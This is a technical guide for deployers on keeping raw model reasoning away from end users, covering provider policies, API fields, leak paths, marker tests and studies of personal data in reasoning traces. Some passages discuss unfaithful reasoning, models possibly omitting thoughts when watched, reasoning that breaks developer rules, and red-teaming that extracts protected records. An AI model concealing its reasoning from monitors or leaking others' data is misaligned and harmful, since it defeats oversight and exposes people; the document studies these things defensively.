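# How deployers should handle raw model reasoning that end users should not see

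## What raw model reasoning is and why it is often hidden

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before giving its final answer. Its raw reasoning is the full text of that work, before anyone edits or shortens it. Researchers also call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

Models that write this text do much better on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and its reasoning model o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Accuracy rose further the longer o1 worked. The text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers. In the guide's sample record of a single request, reasoning made up 1,024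 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced, so most of what a reasoning model writes may never reach the person who asked the question.

The following example of raw reasoning is invented. A furniture shop runs a support assistant on a reasoning model. The shop has given the model developer instructions (also called the system prompt), which users normally do not see. A customer writes that her new desk arrived scratched and asks for a partial refund.

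| Raw reasoning | Reasoning summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wants money back, scratched desk. Order record: Dana Whitlock, 14 Mill Lane, desk $240. Two damage claims already this year. Is she trying it on? Can't tell from this. Instructions: open at 10%, go to 25% if the customer pushes, never mention the 25%. 10% of 240 = 24. Wait, do I need a photo? Only above $50. OK, offer $24. | Looking up the order and the damage policy, then working out a partial refund. | I'm sorry your desk arrived scratched. I can refund $24, which is 10% of the price, to your card today. Would you like me to do that? |

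The raw reasoning contains a home address, a suspicion about the customer and the shop's bargaining limit, none of which appear in the answer. The reasoning summary is a shorter text about the raw reasoning, usually written by a second model, and it may not read like an excerpt. OpenAI's guide includes a real summary of a model's reasoning about what the capital of France is. The summary is several sentences long and includes a thought about adding "just a hint of that charm", while the answer is six words long.

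Raw reasoning reads like rough notes because training can reward the answer without constraining the reasoning that leads to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and correct formatting, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. In the middle of an algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly worse performance so that people could read the reasoning.

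### Ordinary text between markers

A model produces its reasoning and its answer in one stream, separated only by markers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, label each message with a channel. In an example from OpenAI's (2025) guide to this format, the model receives the question "What is 2 + 2?" It notes in a message on the "analysis" channel that this is simple arithmetic, then writes "2 + 2 = 4." in a separate message on the "final" channel. DeepSeek's models instead put the reasoning between a pair of "think" tags. A parser, a small program that looks for the markers, then sends the reasoning and the answer to separate fields.

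In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) complains that the industry has made reasoning traces sound exotic when "they really are just text". He calls the place where the reasoning appears "a learned convention". DeepSeek taught its model this convention by rewarding it equally for putting its reasoning inside tags and for answering correctly. A model can fail to follow the convention, and its reasoning then appears in the answer. Nothing in the text itself keeps the reasoning secret, and whoever runs the parser decides where it goes.

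### Provider, deployer and end user

The provider is the company that makes the model or serves it through a programming interface. The deployer is the organization that puts the model into a product or service, like the furniture shop, and the end user is the person who uses the product, like the customer with the desk. Advice about raw reasoning can differ for deployers and end users. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* asks services that host gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning to developers, because the model needs to read it again after each tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a search engine or an order database). It also says to keep the raw reasoning off end users' screens.

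What a deployer can do with the text depends on how it came by the model, and there are three possibilities.

A deployer may run an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights it can download. The full raw reasoning then appears on machines the deployer controls, and no other company cleans it up first. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that some businesses would need "extra safeguards" to match the protections built into the models it hosts itself.

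A deployer may rent a closed model, in which case the provider usually keeps the raw reasoning and returns a summary, an encrypted reasoning block, or both. The block contains the raw reasoning in a form that only the provider can read, and the deployer sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it was. But a deployer that rents a model may still receive the raw reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, as of August 2026, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a field beside the answer, so a customer holds the raw text just as it would if it ran the model itself.

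The deployer may also be the provider, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT and Anthropic is for its Claude apps. Such a company has all the raw reasoning its products generate. It also decides how much raw reasoning to give each deployer that rents its models.

### From o1 to gpt-oss, 2024 to 2025

When OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision "has disadvantages", and tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to include in its answer any useful ideas from its reasoning.

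DeepSeek did the opposite when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights under a permissive license and allowed customers to use the model's outputs for distillation, which means training another model on them (DeepSeek, 2025). The company's press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, made clear that those outputs included the chain of thought. In February, OpenAI began showing users a fuller account of the reasoning of a newer model, o3-mini, a change that eWeek reported as following R1's release.

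On 24 February 2025, Anthropic made the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible to users. The one exception, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), was that the company would encrypt any part of the reasoning that involved subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons and had a high potential for harm. The user would then see a notice that the rest of the reasoning was not available. Anthropic called the visible reasoning a research preview and made no promise about later models.

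Within three months, Anthropic was showing less of the raw reasoning. When it released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, it had a smaller model condense long stretches of reasoning. The company said that about 5% needed condensing and the rest was short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted the raw text for advanced prompt writing could ask its sales staff. The next day, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) announced that summaries had also replaced the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini models in AI Studio, the company's site for trying models out. Developers protested in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. Someone from Google's side replied that the programming interface had not included raw reasoning for some months.

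Anthropic has since tightened its restriction. No setting returns the raw text, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. The interface can return a summary, an empty field, or progress updates, which are short notes on what an agent has found and will do next, written for the person watching it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Since anyone could download the weights, the company could not withhold the reasoning as it had with o1, so it asked deployers to withhold it instead. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells deployers that they "should not show raw CoT [chain of thought] to end users" and recommends showing a summary from a second model that also blocks harmful content. This left whoever ran gpt-oss to do work that a provider had done for o1's users.

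### Reasons for showing and for hiding

Anthropic's February 2025 post is unusual in arguing both for and against showing Claude's reasoning. The company gave three reasons for showing it. Users who can follow the reasoning can understand and check an answer more easily, and may get better results. Researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. People also found the reasoning interesting to read, including mathematicians and physicists at Anthropic, who recognized their own way of working through hard problems.

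Anthropic saw drawbacks to showing Claude's raw reasoning. The reasoning was more detached in tone than Claude's answers, because the company had not applied its usual character training there, and it contained wrong and half-finished ideas. Attackers might also study it to find better ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic added a concern it called much more speculative, that models might start leaving things out of their reasoning if they learn in training that others will read it.

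Its remaining objection is that written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. This weakens the argument from trust. Anthropic's results so far suggested that models "very often" base decisions on factors their reasoning never mentions. A user can check the arithmetic in a visible trace, but it is much harder to tell whether the model answered as it did because of that arithmetic. In a footnote, Anthropic raised the possibility of a compromise in which the model would not reveal its reasoning by default but would answer truthfully when asked about it.

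Others have given further reasons for hiding raw reasoning:

- It may contain harmful material, since training has not held it to the same safety standards as the answer, as OpenAI warns users of gpt-oss.
- It may repeat confidential developer instructions.
- It makes for a worse product in the eyes of some providers, and OpenAI listed user experience among its grounds for hiding o1's.
- It has commercial value, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage too; rivals can use it for distillation.
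- Hiding it lets a provider leave it uncensored and so more useful for monitoring, which was OpenAI's other main argument.

And for showing it:

- Developers use it to find out why a model went wrong and to write better prompts.
- Customers pay for it, and the developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating to pay for tokens that he could not see.

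Raw reasoning can reveal confidential instructions even when the answer does not. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the developer instructions forbid the model ever to say "5" and tell it to use a decimal between 4 and 5 if necessary. When a user asks it to count to 5, the answer complies, counting to four and ending with "about 4.9". The raw reasoning restates the secret rule and repeatedly uses the forbidden number. OpenAI commented that the model robustly follows such instructions in its output but often disobeys them in its reasoning. A deployer that has tested only the answers therefore knows little about what the reasoning would reveal.

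The amount of harmful material in raw reasoning probably varies by model. OpenAI did not directly supervise gpt-oss's reasoning, whereas DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning together with its answer when training it to be harmless.

Not all of the providers' reasons for hiding raw reasoning apply to deployers. In 2024, OpenAI openly named competitive advantage as a reason. Its later guide for programmers, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives only "for safety" as the reason for using summaries. A furniture shop has no frontier model for rivals to copy, so the commercial argument means little to it. It still has reason to hide the raw reasoning, which contains its customers' records and its own instructions.

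### What a deployer has to weigh

Privacy becomes a concern whenever the model reads a customer's file. In the invented case, the reasoning copied Dana Whitlock's name, address and claims history from the order record, though the refund required only the price of the desk. Those details can leak from every further copy, whether it is on a screen, in a log or in the input to a summarizing model. A filter (a rule, classifier or model that blocks or removes material before the text is shown or stored) can remove some of them.

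Both showing and hiding raw reasoning can damage user trust. A customer who reads "Is she trying it on?" in the model's reasoning will think worse of the shop, but one who gets a refusal without any reasoning has little to check it against. A summary can also do harm if it leaves out the deciding reason.

Liability depends partly on how the text would look to a stranger. The shop's manager would see the line about never mentioning the 25% as a routine bargaining instruction, but a customer's lawyer might see it as concealment. The same trace could help the shop, because it shows that the model's reasoning included the customer's earlier claims but did not count them against her. The shop may have to hand over any traces it keeps, but if it deletes them, it loses whatever evidence they contained in its favor.

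Raw reasoning is also useful for monitoring. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or answers to detect misconduct or error. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what the model is doing. Suppose the model had offered Whitlock less because of her surname. Its answer would still have been a polite offer of a small refund, and the cause might have appeared only in the raw reasoning. If the shop had deleted that reasoning at once to protect her address, it would also have deleted the evidence of why the model offered her less.

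## What the deployer receives, and how to keep it out of the answer

A deployer needs to know which parts of a model's response it can read and which parts it must send back so that the model can continue. The table below lists both for the main interfaces as of late 2026. The entries for closed models follow Anthropic's and OpenAI's November documentation and Google's June page, *Gemini thinking*. Google kept that page's rules in a September edition, *Gemini の思考*.

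| Interface | What the deployer can read | What it sends back | Raw reasoning readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, "omitted" setting (the default on newer models) | Nothing | The "signature" field, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning | No |
| Claude, "summarized" | A summary written by a second model | The signature | No |
| Claude, "updates" (in beta) | Progress updates only | The signature | No |
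| Claude, redacted block (for reasoning withheld on safety grounds) | Nothing | An encrypted "data" field | No |
| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary, on request | The "encrypted_content" field, or only an ID if OpenAI stores the response | No |
| Gemini | A summary, on request | An encrypted signature, or only an ID if Google stores the conversation | No |
| gpt-oss | The full text | The full text, between tool calls | Yes |
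| DeepSeek | The full text, in the "reasoning_content" field | The full text, if the request includes tools | Yes |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba's open-weight models), run by the deployer | The full text, between "think" tags | Whatever the model's prompt template keeps | Yes |

Anthropic's current documentation no longer mentions asking its sales staff for raw text. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full reasoning in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, but the November documentation no longer lists it. A private agreement with a provider might still give access to the raw text, but a deployer that needs raw reasoning for its own monitoring can count on it only with a model it runs itself or rents from a host that passes the text on.

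When a Claude agent uses the "updates" setting, any thinking block that contains text is a progress update, and the product can show it. Under "summarized", progress updates and reasoning summaries arrive in the same kind of block, so the deployer can't tell them apart. A furniture shop that wants its customers to see only "Checking your order" should therefore choose "updates". Hiding the text can make the answer start sooner, but it doesn't save money, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning under every setting.

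### Keeping two copies of each response

The safest arrangement is to keep two copies. The working copy holds everything the model returned, unedited and in its original order. It stays on the deployer's server, ready to go back with the next request. The display copy holds only what the user may see. To build it, the software picks out the parts it knows to be the answer:

- For Claude, these are the blocks of type "text".
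- For OpenAI's hosted models, they are the assistant's messages, and where a message has a "phase" label, only those labelled "final_answer".
- For Gemini, they are the text in steps of type "model_output".
- For gpt-oss, they are the messages on the final channel.
- For DeepSeek, they are the "content" field.

Displaying only selected fields is safer than deleting the ones that hold raw reasoning. OpenAI pointed out in August 2025 that some companies hosting gpt-oss call the raw reasoning field "reasoning" and others call it "reasoning_content". If the shop's software deletes "reasoning_content" and displays everything else, customers will see the raw reasoning as soon as the shop moves to a host that uses the other name.

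The working copy, by contrast, needs to keep every part, since a missing one can break the conversation. Anthropic warns about code that keeps only blocks of type "thinking" when it sends a conversation back. Redacted blocks have their own type, so this code silently drops them.

Software that translates between interfaces can also lose the labels. OpenAI's "phase" label separates "commentary", such as a remark before a tool call, from the final answer. OpenAI says that if the label is missing when the deployer sends the history back, the model may treat a remark as a finished answer and stop early. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, notes in its documentation that the older, widely copied Chat Completions format has no place for the label because a response can contain only one message per choice. Similarly, according to LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*,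 programs written for OpenAI's format do not fully support Claude's thinking when the model uses tools. A deployer that reaches its model through an intermediary service should inspect the responses it receives, since labels described in the provider's documentation may have been lost on the way.

### The three channels of gpt-oss

A company that runs gpt-oss on its own serving software must itself separate the raw reasoning from the answer. The output format has an analysis channel for raw reasoning, a final channel for the answer, and a third channel called commentary.

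The commentary channel is harder to handle because it mixes messages for the user with messages for other software. It usually carries function calls, such as a request to the shop's order database. Occasionally it carries a preamble, a short message telling the user what the model is about to do. In an example from OpenAI, the preamble is a plan to generate a web page, write the program that serves it and then start the server. The deployer's software can display preambles and hide function calls by checking the header, where a function call names a recipient.

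The deployer should send old reasoning back to the model only if the model hasn't finished answering. Once the model has written a message to the final channel, the deployer should drop the earlier analysis messages from the next prompt, but can keep the function calls. If the user in OpenAI's 2 + 2 example then asks about 9 / 2, the new prompt contains both questions and the first answer, but not the model's note about simple arithmetic.

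If the model's last message was a tool call, the deployer has to include the model's reasoning in the next prompt. For example, if a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model may reason that it needs the weather function and then call it. The next prompt must include that reasoning as well as the call and its result. According to OpenAI, the deployer keeps all analysis messages since the previous final answer until the next final answer arrives.

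Suppose Dana Whitlock, the customer with the scratched desk, is talking to a gpt-oss assistant. While the model looks up her order, the deployer has to send its reasoning back with each request. Once the model has offered her $24, the serving software drops that reasoning, including the copy of her address and the question "Is she trying it on?" If she then asks for more, the earlier suspicion is no longer in the model's input, though the model can generate it again from the order record.

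Code written for gpt-oss can fail with other models. DeepSeek requires deployers to send back the full reasoning in all later requests that carry tools, even after the model has answered. Xiaomi has a similar rule for its MiMo models, and its API rejects requests that break it, according to the company's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*. Users of the code editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *Compatibility with DeepSeek model's design to return reasoning content after tool calls?* that requests to DeepSeek V4 failed with an error saying the reasoning "must be passed back to the API". A deployer that deletes all reasoning from its conversation history to protect privacy could break its product in the same way.

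Newer closed models also reuse more of their old reasoning. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 by default use only the reasoning produced since the user's last message, while GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns. Claude Opus models have kept earlier reasoning since version 4.5. The reasoning such a model writes about a customer after her first message can therefore influence its answers for the rest of the conversation.

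### One gpt-oss response, field by field

OpenAI's newer Responses format has separate fields for a summary and the raw reasoning. OpenAI's example is a gpt-oss response to a question about covering Pluto with gold. The first four rows below describe the reasoning item in that example, and the last two describe the function call and the answer that can follow it.

| Field | What it holds | Screen | Model | Log |
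|---|---|---|---|---|
| "type" | The word "reasoning" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "id" | A long identifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| "summary" | A heading about calculating the volume of gold, then the start of a summary | Yes, after a check | Not needed | Yes |
| "content" | Raw text beginning "The user asked me to think" | Never | Yes, until the model gives its final answer | Only a restricted one |
| Function call | The tool's name and what the model asked it to do | No | Yes | Restricted, if it contains personal data |
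| Message text, type "output_text" | The answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "summary" field is optional. If it is empty, the software should show nothing in its place. A programmer who falls back on "content" to avoid a blank panel will put the raw reasoning on the screen.

Since the summary and the raw text sit in the same object, the server has to separate them. If the shop's server forwards the whole object to the customer's browser and relies on the web page to display only the summary, the page will look right, but anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can read the "content" field.

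OpenAI's hosted models return a reasoning item with nearly the same structure as the one from gpt-oss. According to a field list in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, the item has an "encrypted_content" field, and the "content" array is for gpt-oss's unencrypted reasoning. A deployer that switches from a hosted model to gpt-oss without changing its code may therefore start saving readable reasoning where it used to save encrypted text.

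### Why encrypted blocks must go back unchanged

Like gpt-oss, Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call, and Anthropic's server recovers it by decrypting the signature. The deployer cannot substitute its own version, because the server ignores any text added to an omitted block. The deployer can send all the old blocks, and Anthropic's interface filters out the ones the model no longer needs.

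For some newer Claude models, the interface runs a stricter check, which tests whether the developer instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since Claude produced the block. If any have, the request fails unless the deployer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* presents the check as a defense against distillation. It applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

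Anthropic also ties blocks from four of these models (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) to the account that produced them and any linked accounts. This helps protect privacy, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript cannot use an unlinked account to extract its reasoning. If an unlinked account sends a block, the interface drops it and Claude answers without it.

The shop cannot edit an encrypted block, which makes it harder to remove a customer's data. Suppose Whitlock asks the shop to delete her address while the conversation is still open. The shop can delete it from the messages, but Claude may have copied it into its reasoning, which the shop cannot read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer page with the same title as the support article, therefore tells developers to remove every thinking block after the first appearance of the deleted material, so Claude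 has to continue without that reasoning.

OpenAI introduced similar checks with GPT-6.2. Its interface drops a reasoning item if someone has edited an earlier part of the conversation or the end user's identifier has changed, and reports the reason in a field called "input_transformations". Google's Gemini 3 models reject a request if a required signature is missing after a function call, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. When Gemini streams a response, the signature may arrive in a part with no text, so code that discards empty parts can lose it.

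### Where reasoning escapes

Reasoning most often reaches users because software treats it as an answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 sometimes returns intermediate reasoning steps in final `output_text` blocks*, a developer reported that GPT-5 occasionally put text such as "Ok, now i will check the account. done." before the real answer. The developer's code collected every assistant message and joined the text. Another user noticed that the separate reasoning field was empty whenever this happened, which suggests the model had written its reasoning in the wrong place.

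The developer later began sending OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items back with each request and did not see the problem again. Another participant reported the same result. The evidence that this fixed the problem is weak, because neither ran a controlled comparison and the original developer had never managed to reproduce it on demand. In any case, OpenAI recommends sending the items back for tool use.

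A third participant tried to clean up the text afterwards with a rule that cuts it off at phrases such as "hmm", "let's" and "I'll". The rule can easily damage a good answer. If the shop's assistant wrote "Thanks for the photo. I'll refund $24 today," the customer would see only "Thanks for the photo."

A setting that hides reasoning can remove only what the host's software has recognized as reasoning, so misplaced text may still reach the user. In *GPT-OSS-120B*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Groq, a developer who had set reasoning to "hidden" reported stray text in 4 of 10 requests. One response began "Sure! Let's talk", broke into fragments and then included an apology for the glitch. The developer linked the fault to using three or more tools, but another user saw it with only one, and someone who tried to reproduce it could not. The fragments may have been reasoning or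 gibberish, but the setting did not remove them.

Turning reasoning off does not remove the risk. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, can occasionally write tool calls as plain text or include internal tags in its visible output.

Streaming makes mistakes harder to correct, because the user sees each piece of text as it arrives. gpt-oss's raw reasoning and its answer arrive as differently named events, so code should match the exact names. Models that use "think" tags need more care. With DeepSeek V4, the prompt supplies the opening tag, so the model's output contains only the closing one. A program that waits for an opening tag to start hiding text will show all the reasoning. The same can happen if the model reaches its length limit before it writes the closing tag, since the whole response is then reasoning. The software should hide everything until the complete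 closing tag has arrived, then show only the text that follows.

Even if the screen is clean, reasoning can escape through other copies of the conversation:

- Stored chat history may contain the whole response. If the product reloads an old conversation from that record, reasoning it hid the first time can appear.
- Exports and shared links may draw on the same record, so the deployer should build them from the display copy.
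- Error reports often include the request that failed. After a tool call, that request contains the reasoning, and the report may go to the user or to an outside company that tracks faults.
- Files on the user's machine are a risk with coding assistants and other agents that save a conversation locally in order to resume it. With an open-weight model, the user can open the file and read the reasoning.

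A deployer can avoid holding some of these copies by having the provider store the conversation. OpenAI and Google both support this, and the deployer continues the conversation by sending an ID. The provider then holds the stored reasoning, which matters for retention.

### Requests for reasoning in the answer

A model can also write its internal reasoning into the answer because someone asked it to. Anthropic now treats such requests as a reason for refusal on several Claude models, and its *Refusals and fallback* lists them under the category "reasoning_extraction".

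A deployer can trigger the refusal by accident. Before reasoning models, developers often told a model to think step by step in a scratchpad before answering, and they added a "reasoning" field to structured output. Anthropic lists both among the common causes, along with requests for private notes or a running log of the model's reasoning. These instructions may be in the developer instructions or a tool description, where a customer never sees them.

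The refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that looks only for errors will miss it. If it comes before any output, the content is empty and the customer may see a blank message. If it comes partway through, Anthropic tells deployers to discard what has already arrived, so a product that streams answers has to remove text from the screen. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for these refusals, even when they come before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives.

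Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the deployer should change the prompt instead of retrying. The deployer can still ask Claude for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what it did. The shop could replace "show your reasoning" with "tell the customer which part of the damage policy applies".

Users can sometimes draw hidden reasoning out of a model despite such measures, so hiding it is no guarantee of secrecy.

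### Tests that catch leaks

The most useful test is to put a unique marker in the developer instructions and search for it in everything that reaches the user. The shop might name its refund rule "heron7741quill" and run a few hundred test conversations about damaged furniture. A marker with only letters and digits is easier to find because it stays the same when software converts the text for a web page or a file. A second marker, in an invented customer's address, shows whether material from the order record reaches the user.

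The search has to cover the screen, the data sent to the browser, exported chats, error reports and any files the product leaves on the user's machine. For streamed answers, the tester should join the pieces before searching, since the marker may be split between two of them.

A clean result means little if the model never wrote the marker in its reasoning. With an open-weight model, the shop can check the raw text first and reword the rule if the marker rarely appears there, but it can't check a closed model's raw text. Even a good marker will miss a leak that paraphrases the rule, such as telling the customer that the shop can go to 25%.

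The shop can avoid depending on the model's behavior by feeding its own software prepared responses with a marker in every hidden field. These should include the awkward cases:

1. The reasoning is under "reasoning" in one response and "reasoning_content" in another.
2. The closing tag is missing, or arrives in two pieces.
3. The response stops at the length limit before the answer begins.
4. A preamble and a tool call arrive together on the commentary channel.
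5. The summary is empty, or Claude returns a redacted block.
6. The provider rejects the request, or refuses partway through an answer.

In each case, no marker should reach the user, and the next request should still contain everything the model needs, because a fix for a leak can easily break the replay. These tests give the same result every time, so the shop can repeat them whenever it changes its software, model or host.

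Finding rare faults takes many live conversations. If a leak occurred in 4 of 10 requests, as in the Groq report, ten test conversations would almost certainly reveal it. If it occurred once in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once, so it should keep searching for the markers after launch. It can also flag answers that arrive with an empty reasoning field, the sign that a GPT-5 user noticed. The shop should check flagged answers rather than block them automatically, because models sometimes skip reasoning on easy questions and some settings always leave the field empty.

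For gpt-oss, OpenAI also publishes a test program that checks whether a host returns responses in the right form and whether the model calls the right tools. It has an option for streaming. A good host should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% both on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and on how often all of them do. OpenAI describes the program as largely a smoke test, a quick check for major faults. It can reveal a host that loses the reasoning between tool calls, but it doesn't check whether the shop's own website sends that reasoning to customers.

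## Testing what the raw reasoning contains

The marker tests show whether reasoning leaks, but a deployer also needs to know what people would see if it did. In published tests, models often copied personal records into their reasoning, and instructions not to do so made little difference. Severely harmful material was much rarer. The evidence on confidential instructions is limited to a few examples.

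A deployer using another company's closed model usually cannot run such tests on the raw text. It would learn little from testing an open-weight model instead, because results vary widely even between two sizes of the same model.

### Personal data

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 models as personal assistants that hold a user's details and act for them. In the main experiment, each model received one of 20 invented profiles with 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. The researchers then asked the model whether it should share a particular field, which depends on the task, since a doctor may need the user's age but a restaurant does not. The prompt also told the models to use placeholders instead of real personal data in their reasoning.

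The reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one real value from the profile.

The researchers then made three of the models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with words such as "But, wait". When the reasoning grew from 175 tokens to 1,050, the answers' privacy score rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose too, by 12.35 points. A deployer that looked only at the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had improved privacy.

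To find out why models copy personal data into their reasoning, Green and colleagues read 100 traces that contained it. In about three quarters of them, the model had recalled the piece of data it was asked about. For example, when asked about the user's age, it wrote the age down and then considered whether to share it.

Removing private data from the reasoning before the model answers can make the answer less useful. The researchers paused the models at the end of their reasoning, replaced each private value with a placeholder, and then let them answer. Privacy improved by about 3 points on average, but the models' score for sharing what the task required fell by about 8. A deployer can avoid this loss by removing private data only from the copies it displays or logs and leaving the copy the model works from unchanged.

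A company's assistant may also hold records about people other than the user. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested this with invented services, including a hospital portal and a tax office. The developer instructions contained three people's records and a rule that each person could receive only their own data. One of the three was the logged-in user, who tried to obtain another person's record. In some requests, the user quoted a wrong social security number and asked the model to correct it.

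Each of eight reasoning models received 630 such requests. The table shows the percentage of complete replies that contained a protected record.

| Model | Only in the reasoning | In the reasoning, the answer or both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 3% |
| Apertus 8B | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 16% |
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 50% |
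| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 50% |

A model can leak often and still have a low figure for leaks found only in the reasoning. Apertus 8B's figure is low because its answers usually revealed the protected record. Olmo 3.1 32B's answers almost never did, so a test of answers alone would have ranked it among the safest models, even though half of its replies contained a protected record, counting the reasoning.

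The reasoning behind a short answer can also contain much more than the answer itself. When the user asked yes-or-no questions about another person's record, the reasoning contained that record in 36% to 87% of replies, depending on the model, while the one-word answer did not.

Otroshi Shahreza then added an instruction telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning. It did not significantly reduce these leaks in any of the seven models tested, and in Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13% to 17%. This agrees with what Green and colleagues found with placeholders, so a deployer should not rely on such an instruction.

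Some models copied records even when the question was unrelated to them. When asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's data in 32% of replies, compared with 7% or fewer for each of the other models. None of the models leaked anything when the instructions contained no records.

The surest protection is therefore to keep unnecessary data away from the model. If the shop's order tool returned only the price and delivery date of Dana Whitlock's desk, the model could not copy her address into its reasoning.

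Reasoning kept from earlier turns can leak too. In another test, Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record from the instructions after the first reply, leaving the only copy in the model's earlier reasoning. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did.

These percentages show that the choice of model matters a great deal. They come from models under attack with no access controls, so they do not predict how often a finished product would leak.

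*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reported that average leakage of personal data rose from 52.3% to 86.3% when the researchers asked models to explain their steps. They tested six model families with 11 types of invented personal data, running 100 trials for each combination. In each trial, they gave the model a detail, such as a social security number, then asked for it either directly or with a request for a list of reasoning steps and a final answer. A policy against restating personal data was supposed to apply in both cases.

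The steps in this study were ordinary output that the prompt requested, not the hidden reasoning that a reasoning model writes on its own. The study also provides little evidence of how often models copy data unprompted, because the question asked for the detail outright. It does show that asking for steps can make a model reveal data it would usually withhold. Llama 3.3 gave the social security number in 4% of trials when asked directly and in 100% when asked for steps. OpenAI's o3 leaked least overall, but its average still rose from 17% to 64%. Deployers whose prompts or output formats still ask for a "reasoning" field may face the same risk.

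### Filters for personal data

Ahrend and colleagues also compared four kinds of filter, using two models for the kind that relies on a language model as judge. They scored each filter on the share of leaked data it caught and on a measure they called risk-weighted F1, which also penalizes false alarms. Risk-weighted F1 counts a credit card or social security number nine times as much as a name, and a phone number three times as much.

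| Filter | How it works | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Look for patterns, such as "@" for an email address | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple classifier | Judges the text by the words in it | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | A small model that picks out names, numbers and similar items | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | A language model decides whether the text leaks | 49% | 0.68 |
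| Claude Opus as judge | The same, with a stronger model | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive numbers. The ranking is uncertain because the averages cover only six models and the two filters' margins of error overlap. The rules are easy to check but crude. They had no pattern for names or job titles, and their pattern for a social security number was a hyphen, which appears in plenty of harmless text.

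All the filters did poorly on DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1, where the simple rules scored highest at 0.64. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning reworded the data in ways the filters missed. A deployer should therefore test a filter on traces from its own model before using it to clean logs or check summaries.

Otroshi Shahreza's results also suggest this. Two language models acting as judges agreed with an exact search on about 95% of answers, but on only 85% and 74% of reasoning traces. Part of the disagreement was over what to count, because the judges included a diagnosis that the user had mentioned in the question. An exact search can also miss terms, because most of the tested models reasoned in English and sometimes translated records from German, French or Italian. The search therefore has to include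 each term in every language the model might use.

### Confidential instructions

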